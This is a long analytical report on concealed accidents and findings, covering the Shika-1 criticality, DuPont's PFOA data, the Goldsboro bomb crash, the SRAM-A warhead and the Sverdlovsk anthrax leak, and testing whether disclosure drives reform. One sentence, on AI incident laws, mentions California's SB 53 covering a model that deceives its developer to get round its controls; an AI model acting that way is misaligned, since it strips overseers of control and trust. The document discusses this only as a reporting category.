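# Concealed Accidents and Near-Misses: How Long They Stayed Hidden, What Exposed Them and Whether Disclosure Brought Reform

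## What counts as a concealed accident and how to test whether disclosure mattered

A concealed accident is one that an organisation keeps from people who have a right or a need to know about it. Governments, laboratories and companies have hidden accidents, near-misses and worrying research findings for anywhere from months to decades. A common claim is that these secrets bring no reform until someone discloses them.

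On 18 June 1999, during an inspection of the Shika-1 nuclear reactor in Japan, three control rods dropped out of position and a chain reaction ran for fifteen minutes with the lid of the reactor vessel off. According to White's *Shika-1 Uncontrolled Criticality Incident Cover-up*, the plant's manager decided not to report the event, and the plant kept no records of it. On 15 March 2007 the owner, Hokuriku Electric, admitted the event to the regulator, which ordered the reactor to shut down the same day.

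That order came so quickly that disclosure appears to have caused it. Whether it did depends on what else was happening in 2007, and on what counts as an accident, a disclosure and a reform.

### Accidents, near-misses and alarming findings

US aviation rules (eCFR) define an accident as an occurrence in which someone suffers death or serious injury or the aircraft receives substantial damage. The same test works outside aviation, where an accident is an unplanned event that did serious harm. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not because of luck or a last safeguard. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) similarly defines a near-miss in medicine as an act or omission that could have harmed the patient but did not because of "chance, prevention, or mitigation". Some events are both. When a bomber crashes and kills crew members but its bombs fail to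 explode, the crash is an accident and the averted explosion is a near-miss.

Shika-1 was a near-miss. No worker was hurt and no radiation escaped, and World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* (2007) reports a provisional rating of level 2, an "incident", on the international scale of nuclear events. How close it came to an accident is less certain. Hokuriku Electric reconstructed the event almost eight years later, and its plant had kept no records of it. The company offered two versions, one in which the reactor reached 2% of its capacity and one in which power spiked to 15%, and said that neither would have damaged the fuel.

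Whether an event counts as an accident or a near-miss often decides whether anyone has to be told. Other Japanese power companies had also seen control rods drop during inspections, but they had not reported the cases because, they said, the law required a report only if the reactor made an emergency shutdown. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that laws on artificial intelligence now draw the line in different places. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which it defines mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is hurt. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incidents"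 for actual harm and "hazards" for potential harm. An organisation can therefore keep a near-miss quiet without breaking any law, so whether it concealed the event depends on whether people had a right or need to know, not on whether its silence was legal.

An alarming internal finding is a result in an organisation's own data that points to serious harm, even though no accident has happened. In 1981 the chemical company DuPont obtained data showing that PFOA, a chemical it used in connection with Teflon, passed from pregnant workers to their unborn children. US law requires a manufacturer to report immediately to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In its memorandum on the settlement with DuPont, the EPA says it knew nothing of these data until March 2001, when the lawyer Robert Bilott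 sent it documents he had obtained in a lawsuit over drinking water.

Findings like this belong with accidents because the organisation faces the same decision about whether to tell, and silence can do more damage. A crash is over before an airline starts to hide it, but people went on drinking the tap water near DuPont's West Virginia plant after the company understood in 1987 that it exceeded the company's own limit for PFOA. A good objection to including findings is that data are more open to argument than wreckage. DuPont was ready to argue that the 1981 results were inconclusive and merely confirmed the animal studies it had already submitted, while EPA replied that it had never before had human data on the point. A finding therefore counts as concealed only if someone inside the organisation could see how serious it was.

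### What organisations hide, and from whom

An organisation can hide that an event happened at all, as Hokuriku Electric did. It can admit the event but lie about the cause, as Soviet officials did when they blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. It can admit an accident but hide how close it came to disaster, as the US government did after a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. Or it can hide a finding about harm, as DuPont did. The evidence available to outsiders differs in each case. When an organisation lies about the cause, doctors and scientists can examine the victims, whereas a hidden near-miss may leave only documents and a few people's memories.

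Whom an organisation tells matters as much as what it discloses. If it tells a regulator in confidence, the public still doesn't know, but someone with the power to order a change does. DuPont kept its data from the regulator too. When EPA requested "known toxicological information" about PFOA in May 1997, the company's reply a month later left out the 1981 results.

Other operators are the easiest audience to forget. Control rods slipped at three Japanese plants in 1988, 1991 and 1993, before the 1999 event at Shika, according to Japan Press' *At 4 other N-plants, control rods fell off* (2007). No chain reaction started in those cases, and Hokuriku Electric's engineers did not hear of them. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission and industry ministry both said that sharing such experience could have prevented the Shika event, according to World Nuclear News' *Reactions to Shika 1 criticality*.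 The commission's own statement, *On Ensuring Transparency and the Public's Confidence in the Safety Assurance* (2007), called the cover-up "a refusal to engage" with the system by which nuclear operators worldwide learn from one another's mistakes.

Motive is harder to establish. *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (Chernov and Sornette, 2016) uses "concealment" both for information failing to reach the people who need it, for instance because of complexity or miscommunication, and for deliberately keeping important information secret or misrepresenting it. Most of the cases that matter for disclosure involve a decision to conceal. But insiders seldom write down why they stayed silent, so this report counts denial, secrecy, failure to report and non-publication as concealment when the people responsible knew how serious the matter was.

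### Four dates for every case

Four dates make such different cases comparable: when the event happened, when insiders knew how serious it was, when it was exposed and when any reform came. The concealment period runs from when insiders knew to when the event was exposed.

| | Shika-1 | DuPont's PFOA data |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June 1999 | 1981 |
| Inside knowledge | 1999, when the plant manager decided not to report | 15 June 1981, the date from which EPA counted |
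| Exposure | 15 March 2007 | 6 March 2001 |
| Concealment period | Nearly 7 years 9 months | Nearly 19 years 9 months |
| First external reform | 15 March 2007, shutdown order | 7 July 2004, EPA files its complaint |

Inside knowledge is the hardest of these to pin down, because a plant manager may know what the board does not. In its guidance on the duty to report chemical risks, EPA (2003) treats a firm as having obtained information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it has done so. That is a sensible rule for accidents too. It gives longer concealment periods than counting from when the chief executive finds out, but it does not reward a company for keeping its executives ignorant.

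In the DuPont case, the maximum penalty depended on how long the data went unreported. EPA counted 7,204 days between the company's obtaining the data and the agency's receiving them, which at the statutory daily rates gave a theoretical maximum of $183,837,500. The agency settled partly because it doubted that it could win so much. DuPont could have argued that a five-year limitation period barred penalties for the first eighteen years, before July 1999, which would have reduced the maximum for the same violation to $16,582,500.

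Exposure means the point at which outsiders could establish the hidden fact, so rumours and unsupported accusations do not count. If a regulator learned the fact before the public did, the two dates have to stay separate, because much of the argument is about the gap between them.

A reform date can refer to an internal fix or an external reform. An internal fix is a change the organisation makes on its own while outsiders do not know about the event. After the 1993 rod incident at its Fukushima Daini plant, for example, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) revised its operating procedure but told no other plant about the incident or the revision. The fix may have made TEPCO's own plant safer, but it did not help prevent the accident at the Shika plant six years later. An external reform is imposed from outside or made under outside pressure, such as a law, a regulator's order, a prosecution,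 a treaty step or the withdrawal of a product after public protest.

External reforms can also be weak. White thought the shutdown order at Shika was far too mild and wanted the government to revoke Hokuriku Electric's licence. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues warn in *During Disaster* (2021) that a new law after a disaster does not show that anyone learned from it, because many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. The date of a reform is therefore of little use without a description of what changed and whether the change dealt with the cause.

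### Four claims about disclosure and reform

People who think about concealed accidents tend to hold one of four views, which partly conflict:

- The necessity claim: no reform comes before public disclosure.
- The acceleration claim: reform would have come anyway, and disclosure only speeds or widens it.
- The harm claim: visible harm drives reform, and information by itself does not.
- The confidentiality claim: confidential reporting to a regulator or a neutral body can do the work of publicity.

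Reform following disclosure does not by itself support any of these views. Outsiders usually learn of a secret, and of any quiet fix that went with it, only when it is exposed. Those that stayed hidden are missing from the record, so the known cases lean towards those where disclosure came before reform. Something else may also have caused both the disclosure and the reform. Hokuriku Electric confessed after the regulator ordered power companies in November 2006 to go through their records, following revelations about mishandled data at hydroelectric dams. *Shika 1 ordered to shut down* (World Nuclear News, 2007) describes the exercise as intended to help change the safety culture of the whole industry. At Shika, a reform effort was therefore already under way and led to the disclosure. The regulator ordered the shutdown afterwards, but it was already intent on reform and might have done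 the same after a private confession.

Dates therefore need support from other evidence. Political scientists use process tracing, in which they work out what traces each explanation should have left in a particular case and then look for them. If an explanation requires a trace that is missing, the explanation fails. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, a methods newsletter, calls this a hoop test. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation when found but doesn't refute it when absent. A minister's letter giving a newspaper report as the reason for a new rule would be smoking-gun evidence that disclosure mattered. The best evidence would confirm one explanation and rule out its rivals, but BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, notes that it is rarely available.

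The claim that reform requires public disclosure is the easiest to refute, because one clear exception defeats it as a general rule. If internal fixes count as reform, TEPCO's revised procedure is already that exception. The claim is worth testing only for external reform, where the exception would be a law or a regulator's order that came while the public still knew nothing. The best evidence for the claim would be a case in which insiders knew both the danger and the remedy, did nothing for years, and then adopted that remedy within weeks of exposure, although they had learned nothing new about either.

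Documents from before the exposure can help test the acceleration claim. Draft rules, budget requests or half-finished repairs that match the later reform would support it, while a reform that nobody had proposed would count against it. Research on what political scientists call focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that draw everyone's attention to a problem, gives the claim some support. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues that such events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. His definition requires that policy makers and the public learn of the event almost simultaneously. A concealed accident does not meet that condition, so its disclosure, perhaps decades later, has to serve as the focusing event.

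The necessity and acceleration claims are hard to tell apart when reform has been deadlocked. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long stalemate in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The spill may have sped up a law that was coming anyway, or the law might never have passed without it, and we cannot tell which from the history of that one law. Comparing it with a similar problem that nobody exposed might settle the question.

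Testing the harm claim requires pairs of cases in which much the same information came out but only one had identifiable victims. The claim gains support if only the case with victims led to reform. Shika counts against it, since the regulator acted within a day on an event that hurt nobody, although several utilities were admitting past lapses at about the same time, which may have influenced the order. Harm is evidently not enough on its own either, as DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings in the United States seize public attention but often lead to no change in policy. The test is also difficult because victims are sometimes the evidence that exposes a secret, so harm and information reach the public together.

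*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator to collect confidential reports of safety incidents. Evidence that confidential reporting can replace publicity would be a hazard that such reports revealed and that operators then removed across an industry without any press coverage. But publicity both teaches others to avoid a mistake and holds someone responsible for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that reporting systems rarely do both, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer a report. Confidential reporting could therefore replace publicity as a way of learning but still fail to hold anyone to account. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a case in which a regulator knew of a danger for years and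 acted only after the public found out.

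## The 1961 Goldsboro bomb accident in declassified documents

The US Air Force announced the crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on the day it happened, 24 January 1961. Reporters learned that a B-52 bomber had crashed with two nuclear weapons aboard, but the government kept secret for about fifty years that one of the bombs had gone through nearly every step that leads to a nuclear explosion. The government made several changes to its nuclear weapons during that time, so the case is a good test of whether a near-miss can bring reform without the public knowing about it.

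### How the crash started the arming sequence

Bickelman (1961) reconstructed the accident from the wreckage and survivors' accounts in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*. Bickelman worked for Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical and safety systems of US nuclear weapons, and reached the base on the night after the crash.

The B-52 was on airborne alert, under which the Strategic Air Command kept armed bombers in the air around the clock in case of a surprise Soviet attack. During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew saw fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The pilot stayed over the ocean to burn off fuel until the leak worsened and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. He then turned for home, lost control while preparing to land, and ordered the crew out. Five of the eight survived and reported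 that both bombs were still aboard and all the switches were at "safe" when they jumped.

The bombs were Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly four megatons. To use one in war, the crew first sent 28 volts from a control box in the aircraft to turn the bomb's Arm/Safe switch. They also pulled a lanyard to remove the safing pins, which held the bomb's arming rods in place. The remaining steps happened automatically once the crew dropped the bomb. The rods came out as it left the aircraft, and a small generator sent a pulse that fired a low-voltage battery. As the bomb fell, pressure switches closed, a parachute slowed it and a timer ran, then fired a high-voltage battery. A crush switch sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground.

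As the aircraft broke up at about 9,000 feet, the twisting fuselage pulled on the lanyards and drew out the pins. After that, falling from a disintegrating bomber had much the same effect on the mechanism as a deliberate drop. Bickelman listed what each bomb had done by the time it landed:

| Step | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
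| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/Safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts apparently never moved |

Bomb 1 landed upright with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute in the trees. Bickelman concluded that only the Arm/Safe switch had prevented a detonation. Bomb 2 fell too fast for its timer to finish. Its impact left a crater five feet deep and nine feet across. People at the site first assumed that its conventional explosives had gone off, but Bickelman could tell from the position of the buried parts that they had not. A 1987 Sandia review, quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), repeated the mistaken claim that they had.

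Bomb 1 therefore came much closer to a nuclear explosion, although several accounts have named bomb 2. An exchange on UNC Libraries' *Is anyone else surprised at the wide attention being given this account* concerned this point, because an earlier article on North Carolina history had named bomb 2, the one without a parachute. Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) also said that the "armed" bomb could have exploded if the shock had not damaged its switch. The confusion comes from bomb 2's indicator, which the impact had turned to "arm" while tearing the switch apart inside. Even a working switch would not have been enough, because the timer had not finished and the high-voltage battery had not fired.

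There is also some minor confusion over the switch's name. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), published by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government records, credits the T-249 with preventing the explosion. But the T-249 was the control box in the aircraft, and Bickelman credited the MC-772, a switch inside the bomb. He could only assume that the T-249 had also been at "safe", because the compartment that held it had burned.

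### What the public knew

The Air Force quickly released the details of the crash, disclosed that the aircraft had carried two nuclear weapons, and said that both were safe and that there was no radiological hazard. According to Bickelman, the local newspapers ran some human-interest stories on the second day and then dropped the subject. The investigators did not definitely locate bomb 2 until late on Friday 27 January, three days after the crash, so the Air Force had called both bombs safe before anyone had examined the second.

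Officials in Washington soon knew more. Bickelman and a colleague left the crash site on 29 January to brief the military branch of the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for making the weapons, and a senior Pentagon office for atomic matters. Sandia made 21 copies of Bickelman's report. In January 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told a private meeting that a nuclear explosion in North Carolina had been averted by "literally the failure of two wires to cross". He was using the near-miss to argue against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

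In 1966, after another bomber accident, military officials publicly described an accidental nuclear explosion as "essentially impossible", according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. In 1981 the Department of Defense published summaries of nuclear weapon accidents. For Goldsboro, it reported that one bomb's parachute had opened, the other bomb had broken apart and no explosion had occurred, but it left out the arming sequence.

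Yet part of the story had leaked. The physicist Ralph Lapp described the near-miss in print in 1962, and for decades people repeated the claim that one bomb had gone through five of its six safety devices. In October 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote a secret memo checking a popular account of the accident. He found errors, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed with its main point. By his count the bomb had four safety mechanisms, not six, and only the Arm/Safe switch had held. He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe.

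The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained Jones's memo through a records request while researching a book on nuclear weapons accidents. He gave it to *The Guardian*, which published it on 20 September 2013, according to Vermont Public's *Document sheds new light on the time the U.S. almost nuked itself* (2013). Some errors persisted after publication. For example, Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* discussed the memo but still incorrectly gave the yield as 24 megatons.

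The technical reports took longer to come out. In June 2014 the National Security Archive published a heavily censored version of Sandia's other report of February 1961, by J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland. In 2021 the Energy Department released a much fuller version, along with Bickelman's report, to a group called Government Attic. The National Security Archive (2022) republished both and added a history of nuclear weapons safety by a retired Sandia engineer, which it had requested in March 2014.

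Stevens's history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), is itself an example of the secrecy. Under rules issued in 1997, anything beyond the official summary of a nuclear accident was secret. So forty years after the crash, Stevens copied the official paragraph on Goldsboro into the less secret version of his history and declined to comment on the examination of the bombs.

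How long the accident's danger stayed hidden depends on how much proof outsiders needed. Lapp's readers could not confirm his story. The notes of McNamara's remark, which the Archive put online some time before 2013, were strong evidence that the government had been alarmed, but they did not show which parts of the bomb had worked. Jones's memo was the first document to give the public a weapons expert's assessment. It became public in September 2013, nearly 52 years and 8 months after the accident in late January 1961.

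### Good design or good luck

People who have read the same evidence disagree about whether the bomb's design or luck prevented a nuclear explosion. Bickelman thought the safety features on both bombs had worked normally. Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, dismisses the alarm as "unfounded hysteria". He points out that the Arm/Safe switch could turn only after two crew members used the aircraft's controls to send the right voltage and current to the bomb for a set time, which nobody had done. Jones concluded from the accident that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert.

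In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein published, one engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that every switch but one had operated. The engineers add that the remaining switch was of a type that had operated inadvertently in more than thirty other incidents.

Those incidents are the best evidence for luck because they undermine Maggelet's argument that only a deliberate act could turn the switch. Weaver explains that small motors drove many of these switches and that a loose wire or short circuit in the aircraft could supply the 28 volts they needed. Stevens describes how four Mark 28 bombs came off an aircraft at an overseas base in 1962 with their switches at "arm". Sandia's investigator spent seven months tracing the fault to a loose nut, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line and bypassed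 the crew's control box. The Pentagon did not count this as an accident because nothing had exploded or burned.

The Mark 28 was a different bomb, though, and Bickelman found no sign that stray current had reached the switch in bomb 1. He also found a second device, the high-voltage safing switch, still at "safe", but did not explain whether it alone could have stopped the explosion. It seems that the first switch worked at Goldsboro but that nobody could have relied on it to work every time.

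No released document can establish how likely an explosion was. Weaver notes that too few weapons had been in accidents to calculate a meaningful failure rate. In the 1970s, Sandia's reviewers could not determine how unsafe a given weapon was in an accident. Senior officials argued that further studies were enough because no bomb had ever gone off by accident. They were treating a record of near-misses as evidence of safety.

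### What changed while the near-miss was secret

Before the crash, Sandia had designed a remedy, a modification called Alt 197 that removed the lanyards from the Mark 39 and a related bomb. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, had also wanted them removed in 1959, though for operational reasons. According to Stevens, the modification kits were already in the supply system when the B-52 came down. De Montmollin and Hoagland urged the Air Force to install them quickly in every such bomb on airborne alert. Bombs of this type stayed in storage until they had been modified.

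This was an internal fix, and newspapers played no part in it. Sandia had proposed it before the accident, after a safety review in the late 1950s, though the accident probably sped up the work.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the accident with leading President Kennedy to make two larger reforms, reducing the Strategic Air Command's alert activity and ordering coded locks for nuclear weapons. Neither link is strong. Stevens traces the order for coded locks, which Kennedy signed in June 1962, to worries about American weapons stationed with NATO allies. Airborne alert continued for seven years after the accident.

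In March 1968 the government adopted numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who wrote them, was worried about an older standard of one chance in a million, which did not specify whether it applied to each weapon or the whole arsenal. If it applied to each weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 carried a risk of about 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a hundred. No politician could defend that. Summaries of what replaced it differ. The National Security Archive's 2014 page describes an annual risk of one in a million for the whole arsenal, but Walske's letter, which Stevens reproduces, sets these limits for each warhead before launch:

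- In normal storage and operation, no more than one chance in a billion over the warhead's lifetime.
- In an abnormal environment such as a fire or crash, no more than one chance in a million per accident or exposure.

Under the limit for normal conditions, the risk for 10,000 weapons falls to about one in 100,000. The limit for accidents, which covers an event like Goldsboro, assumes that the accident has already happened.

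Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, attributes Walske's limits to two publicly known accidents. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and all four of its bombs burned or exploded, contaminating the sea ice. Palomares may well have encouraged the limits, but Thule can hardly have started the work, because Walske had begun discussing them with Sandia in 1967. The letter was also less demanding than it looks, since Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standards to add time or cost to weapon development.

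The pressure for safer designs came largely from Sandia's own engineers. Tom Brumleve, one of the laboratory's safety specialists, wrote a paper titled *Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety*. Managers feared it would damage Sandia's influence in Washington, so they recalled the copies and kept one on file. But they let Brumleve make his case to senior staff in early 1968, and later that year Sandia set up a department to find a new approach. Stevens, who ran it, later said he had promised improvements of orders of magnitude within two years.

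His engineers burned and crushed circuit boards to see how they failed. Designers had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, leaving the weapon dead. Instead, damaged boards could carry current to new places. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, describe the design that followed. It has three main parts:

- An exclusion region is a sealed barrier around the parts needed for a nuclear explosion, which keeps out stray energy.
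- A strong link is a tough mechanical switch in that barrier. It opens a path only on receiving a coded pattern, often 24 steps long, that an accident is extremely unlikely to reproduce. After a wrong signal, most strong links lock.
- A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early in an accident. One example is a capacitor that melts in a fire before the strong link gives way.

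A weapon usually has two strong links of different types, each with its own code. Wolfgang explains that if each has no more than one chance in a thousand of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is no more than one in a million. Engineers can check a one-in-a-thousand failure rate with a reasonable number of tests, but they could not do the same for a single device meant to fail once in a million times.

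The military first fielded this design in 1977, in a version of the B61 bomb. That was sixteen years after Goldsboro, and the public still did not know how close the accident had come to causing a nuclear explosion. The design is therefore evidence that reform can come before disclosure, although the public accidents at Palomares and Thule also contributed to it. Thousands of older weapons remained without it.

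Airborne alert flights continued after Goldsboro, where no plutonium escaped, but ended the day after the Thule crash, which contaminated Danish territory. The sequence supports the view that visible harm moves governments more than a hidden near-miss does. But Thule may have ended a programme that was already in decline. Stevens writes that the Air Force had cut back the flights after Palomares, apparently because they were expensive and missiles had made them less important.

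### The Fowler letter and the SRAM-A missiles

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and soon concluded that many of the older bombs on alert aircraft were unsafe in a fire or crash. He proposed fitting them with the new devices. Sandia's top managers heard the proposal in February 1974, and two vice presidents opposed it. They argued that it would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money should go to research. In April Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took it to the general in charge of the weapons programme in Washington, who did not act on it.

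On 15 November 1974 Fowler wrote to the general that the government should retire, refit or replace the unsafe air-delivered weapons over the next ten years. Until then, he recommended keeping them on alert only where national security absolutely required it. According to Stevens, the response was mostly delay through further safety studies. Two senior officials, one a former Sandia manager by then at the Pentagon, came to see the burned circuit boards and reacted angrily. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979 and made some improvements, but dangerous weapons were still on alert in 1990, by which time Sandia had shown its evidence to about 5,000 people.

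One of them was the W69 warhead on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by B-52s. In 1988 Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised it with the under secretary of energy, who agreed that the matter was serious. Pentagon and Energy Department officials then exchanged letters about it that Stevens calls evasive. That year an Energy Department review led by Gordon Moe warned that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the government settled the safety issues. Shortly before leaving office in 1989, Welber sent another letter about the risk, after softening the draft and addressing it to a lower-ranking official than his staff had proposed, and nobody answered it.

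In April 1989 John Glenn, a US senator, visited Sandia and asked whether the new energy secretary knew about the matter. Moe then received a contract to brief both the energy secretary and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney. Even so, the missiles stayed on alert. In spring 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress that they were concerned. One of them was Sandia's director, Al Narath, who as a vice president in 1974 had opposed Peurifoy's proposal.

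Several days later, in May, the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided not to take the missiles off alert. In June a House committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, appointed three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine nuclear weapons safety. That month Cheney ordered the missiles off the bombers until a safety study was complete.

| | Goldsboro near-miss | SRAM-A warhead |
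|---|---|---|
| Event | 24 January 1961 | No single event; alarming finding |
| Inside knowledge | End of January 1961 | November 1974, the Fowler letter |
| Exposure | 20 September 2013 | May 1990 |
| Concealment period | Nearly 52 years 8 months | About 15½ years |
| Reform | Internal fix under way before the crash; no external reform traceable to the exposure | June 1990, order removing the missiles from alert bombers |

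The SRAM-A case is close to the best evidence the necessity claim could have. Officials had just decided against a remedy they had known about for years, then adopted it within weeks of a newspaper report that contained nothing new to them about the warhead. The case is also evidence against the idea that warning the authorities in confidence is enough. Sandia had warned them repeatedly, and the laboratory's own lawyers concluded in a 1989 review that it had done its duty and more.

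Publicity was not the only pressure on Cheney, though. The hearings and the article came within days of each other, and Congress controlled the money for the weapons programme, so we cannot tell which influenced him more. The government had ordered the safety study before the article appeared, and in July the study found that the weapon was not safe enough. Cheney might have taken the missiles off alert then anyway, and the end of the Cold War had made it easier to do so. Publicity probably brought forward a decision that officials had postponed for years, and without it they might have postponed it again.

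Stevens thought it "nonsensical" to credit the laboratory directors, who he believed were unprepared for the issue. He gave more weight to Moe's persistence, which he thought had harmed Moe's career, and to chance and a leak to the press. Stevens took part in the events he describes and admits that he may not know the whole story. Most of the released files come from Sandia, which was arguing for safer weapons, so the military's reasons for keeping the missiles on alert appear mainly in the words of its critics.

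In December 1990 Cheney made his order permanent and the Drell panel published its report, which Stevens calls the first broad account of nuclear weapons safety that the public could easily read. The next year the defence and energy secretaries signed a joint policy on the safety of nuclear weapons, as the panel had recommended. But in 1998, according to Plummer and Greenwood, the oldest weapons in the US stockpile still had no strong links that required a coded signal.

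## The 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak reconstructed from its victims

In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow, released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The KGB, the Soviet security service, seized the medical records. Scientists later identified the source from where the victims had been and what the disease had done to their bodies. The Goldsboro near-miss came to light through documents instead, because the bomb left no victims to examine.

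### The release

Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of grazing animals such as sheep and cattle. People usually catch it through the skin, occasionally by eating infected meat and very rarely by breathing in the spores. The spores at Sverdlovsk came from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) dated the release to the daytime of Monday 2 April.

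The leak is usually attributed to a missing filter. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, reports that maintenance staff failed to replace a filter in a vent at the anthrax production plant. The machines then ran for several hours, according to a 2026 review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. This account comes from people who had worked in the Soviet weapons programme. A retired general instead told the newspaper *Izvestiya* in 1991 that someone had started work early without turning on the filters. The physical evidence shows that spores got into the air but not how, and Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who led the scientific investigation, says in an interview with Statecraft, *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, that he does not know whether the filter story is true.

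The first victim on record fell ill on 4 April and the last on 15 May. Those who died lived an average of three days after their first symptoms. Meselson's team documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. *The sepsis model*, a medical review, cites a higher estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths, and early press reports put the dead at a thousand or more. The team compared a government list of the dead with graves, autopsy notes and hospital lists and found that the list probably included most or all of the deaths. The number of people who fell ill and recovered is much less certain.

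### What officials told doctors and families

According to the newspaper Dawn, the military did not notify the civilian authorities, and hospital officials were told only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease. That vague warning suggests that someone in the military knew what had happened. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release. By then at least 14 of the 66 victims had died, according to the team's case list. On 12 April the city began sending suspected cases to one hospital with a dedicated intensive care unit.

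An immediate warning might have saved some of the victims, though nobody can say how many. Victims most commonly fell ill nine or ten days after exposure, so many infected people felt well for a week in which they could have taken antibiotics. Those who died spent an average of only a day or two in hospital, which left doctors little time to treat them.

Once doctors had identified the disease, officials falsely blamed contaminated meat. Newspaper articles and posters warned people against uninspected meat, and officials at road checkpoints confiscated and burned it. Medical teams visited patients' homes, disinfected the kitchens, took meat for testing and gave the families antibiotics. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, so workmates and neighbours who had breathed the same air as the victims needed the antibiotics more than the families did.

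From mid-April the authorities offered vaccination in the district where most victims lived, and about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible accepted. The offer came two weeks late and excluded people over 55, who accounted for 13 of the deaths.

In October 1980 a US intelligence report from the city described another story, a rumour that a gas explosion had killed 100 people. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and later Russia's president, recalled an official conclusion that a dog had carried the disease.

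### Suspicion, accusation and proof

A suspicion is a reason to look further, while an accusation commits the accuser to one explanation. Proof requires evidence that other people can check and that rival explanations cannot account for. At Sverdlovsk it took fifteen years to get from one to the other:

| Date | What came out | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reports a germ accident | Suspicion |
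| March 1980 | The United States challenges the Soviet Union over the outbreak | Accusation |
| April 1988 | Soviet doctors present the meat explanation in the United States | Detailed denial |
| 1990 | Russian journalists question the meat explanation | Accusation from inside the country |
| February 1992 | Yeltsin tells President George Bush that the US accusation was right | Private admission |
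| 27 May 1992 | A Russian newspaper prints Yeltsin's account | Public admission |
| March 1993 | Pathologists publish autopsy findings in a US journal | Strong evidence that victims inhaled spores |
| November 1994 | Meselson's team publishes its map and wind data | Proof of the source |

The émigré newspaper gave no details and put the deaths in the thousands. That month a CIA report passed on a Soviet émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths, but treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitriy Ustinov. The Soviet news agency TASS answered the American accusation on 24 March 1980 with an article called "A Germ of Lying".

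The United States correctly identified the source but was wrong about much else. Deaths continued for nearly two months, so its analysts thought the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. They also believed soldiers had handled the response almost alone, but Meselson's team found that the military took little part in the public health work. Outsiders couldn't tell which evidence was sound because most of it was secret.

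The same agencies were accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Wade (1994) reports in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity* that the samples turned out to be bee excrement.

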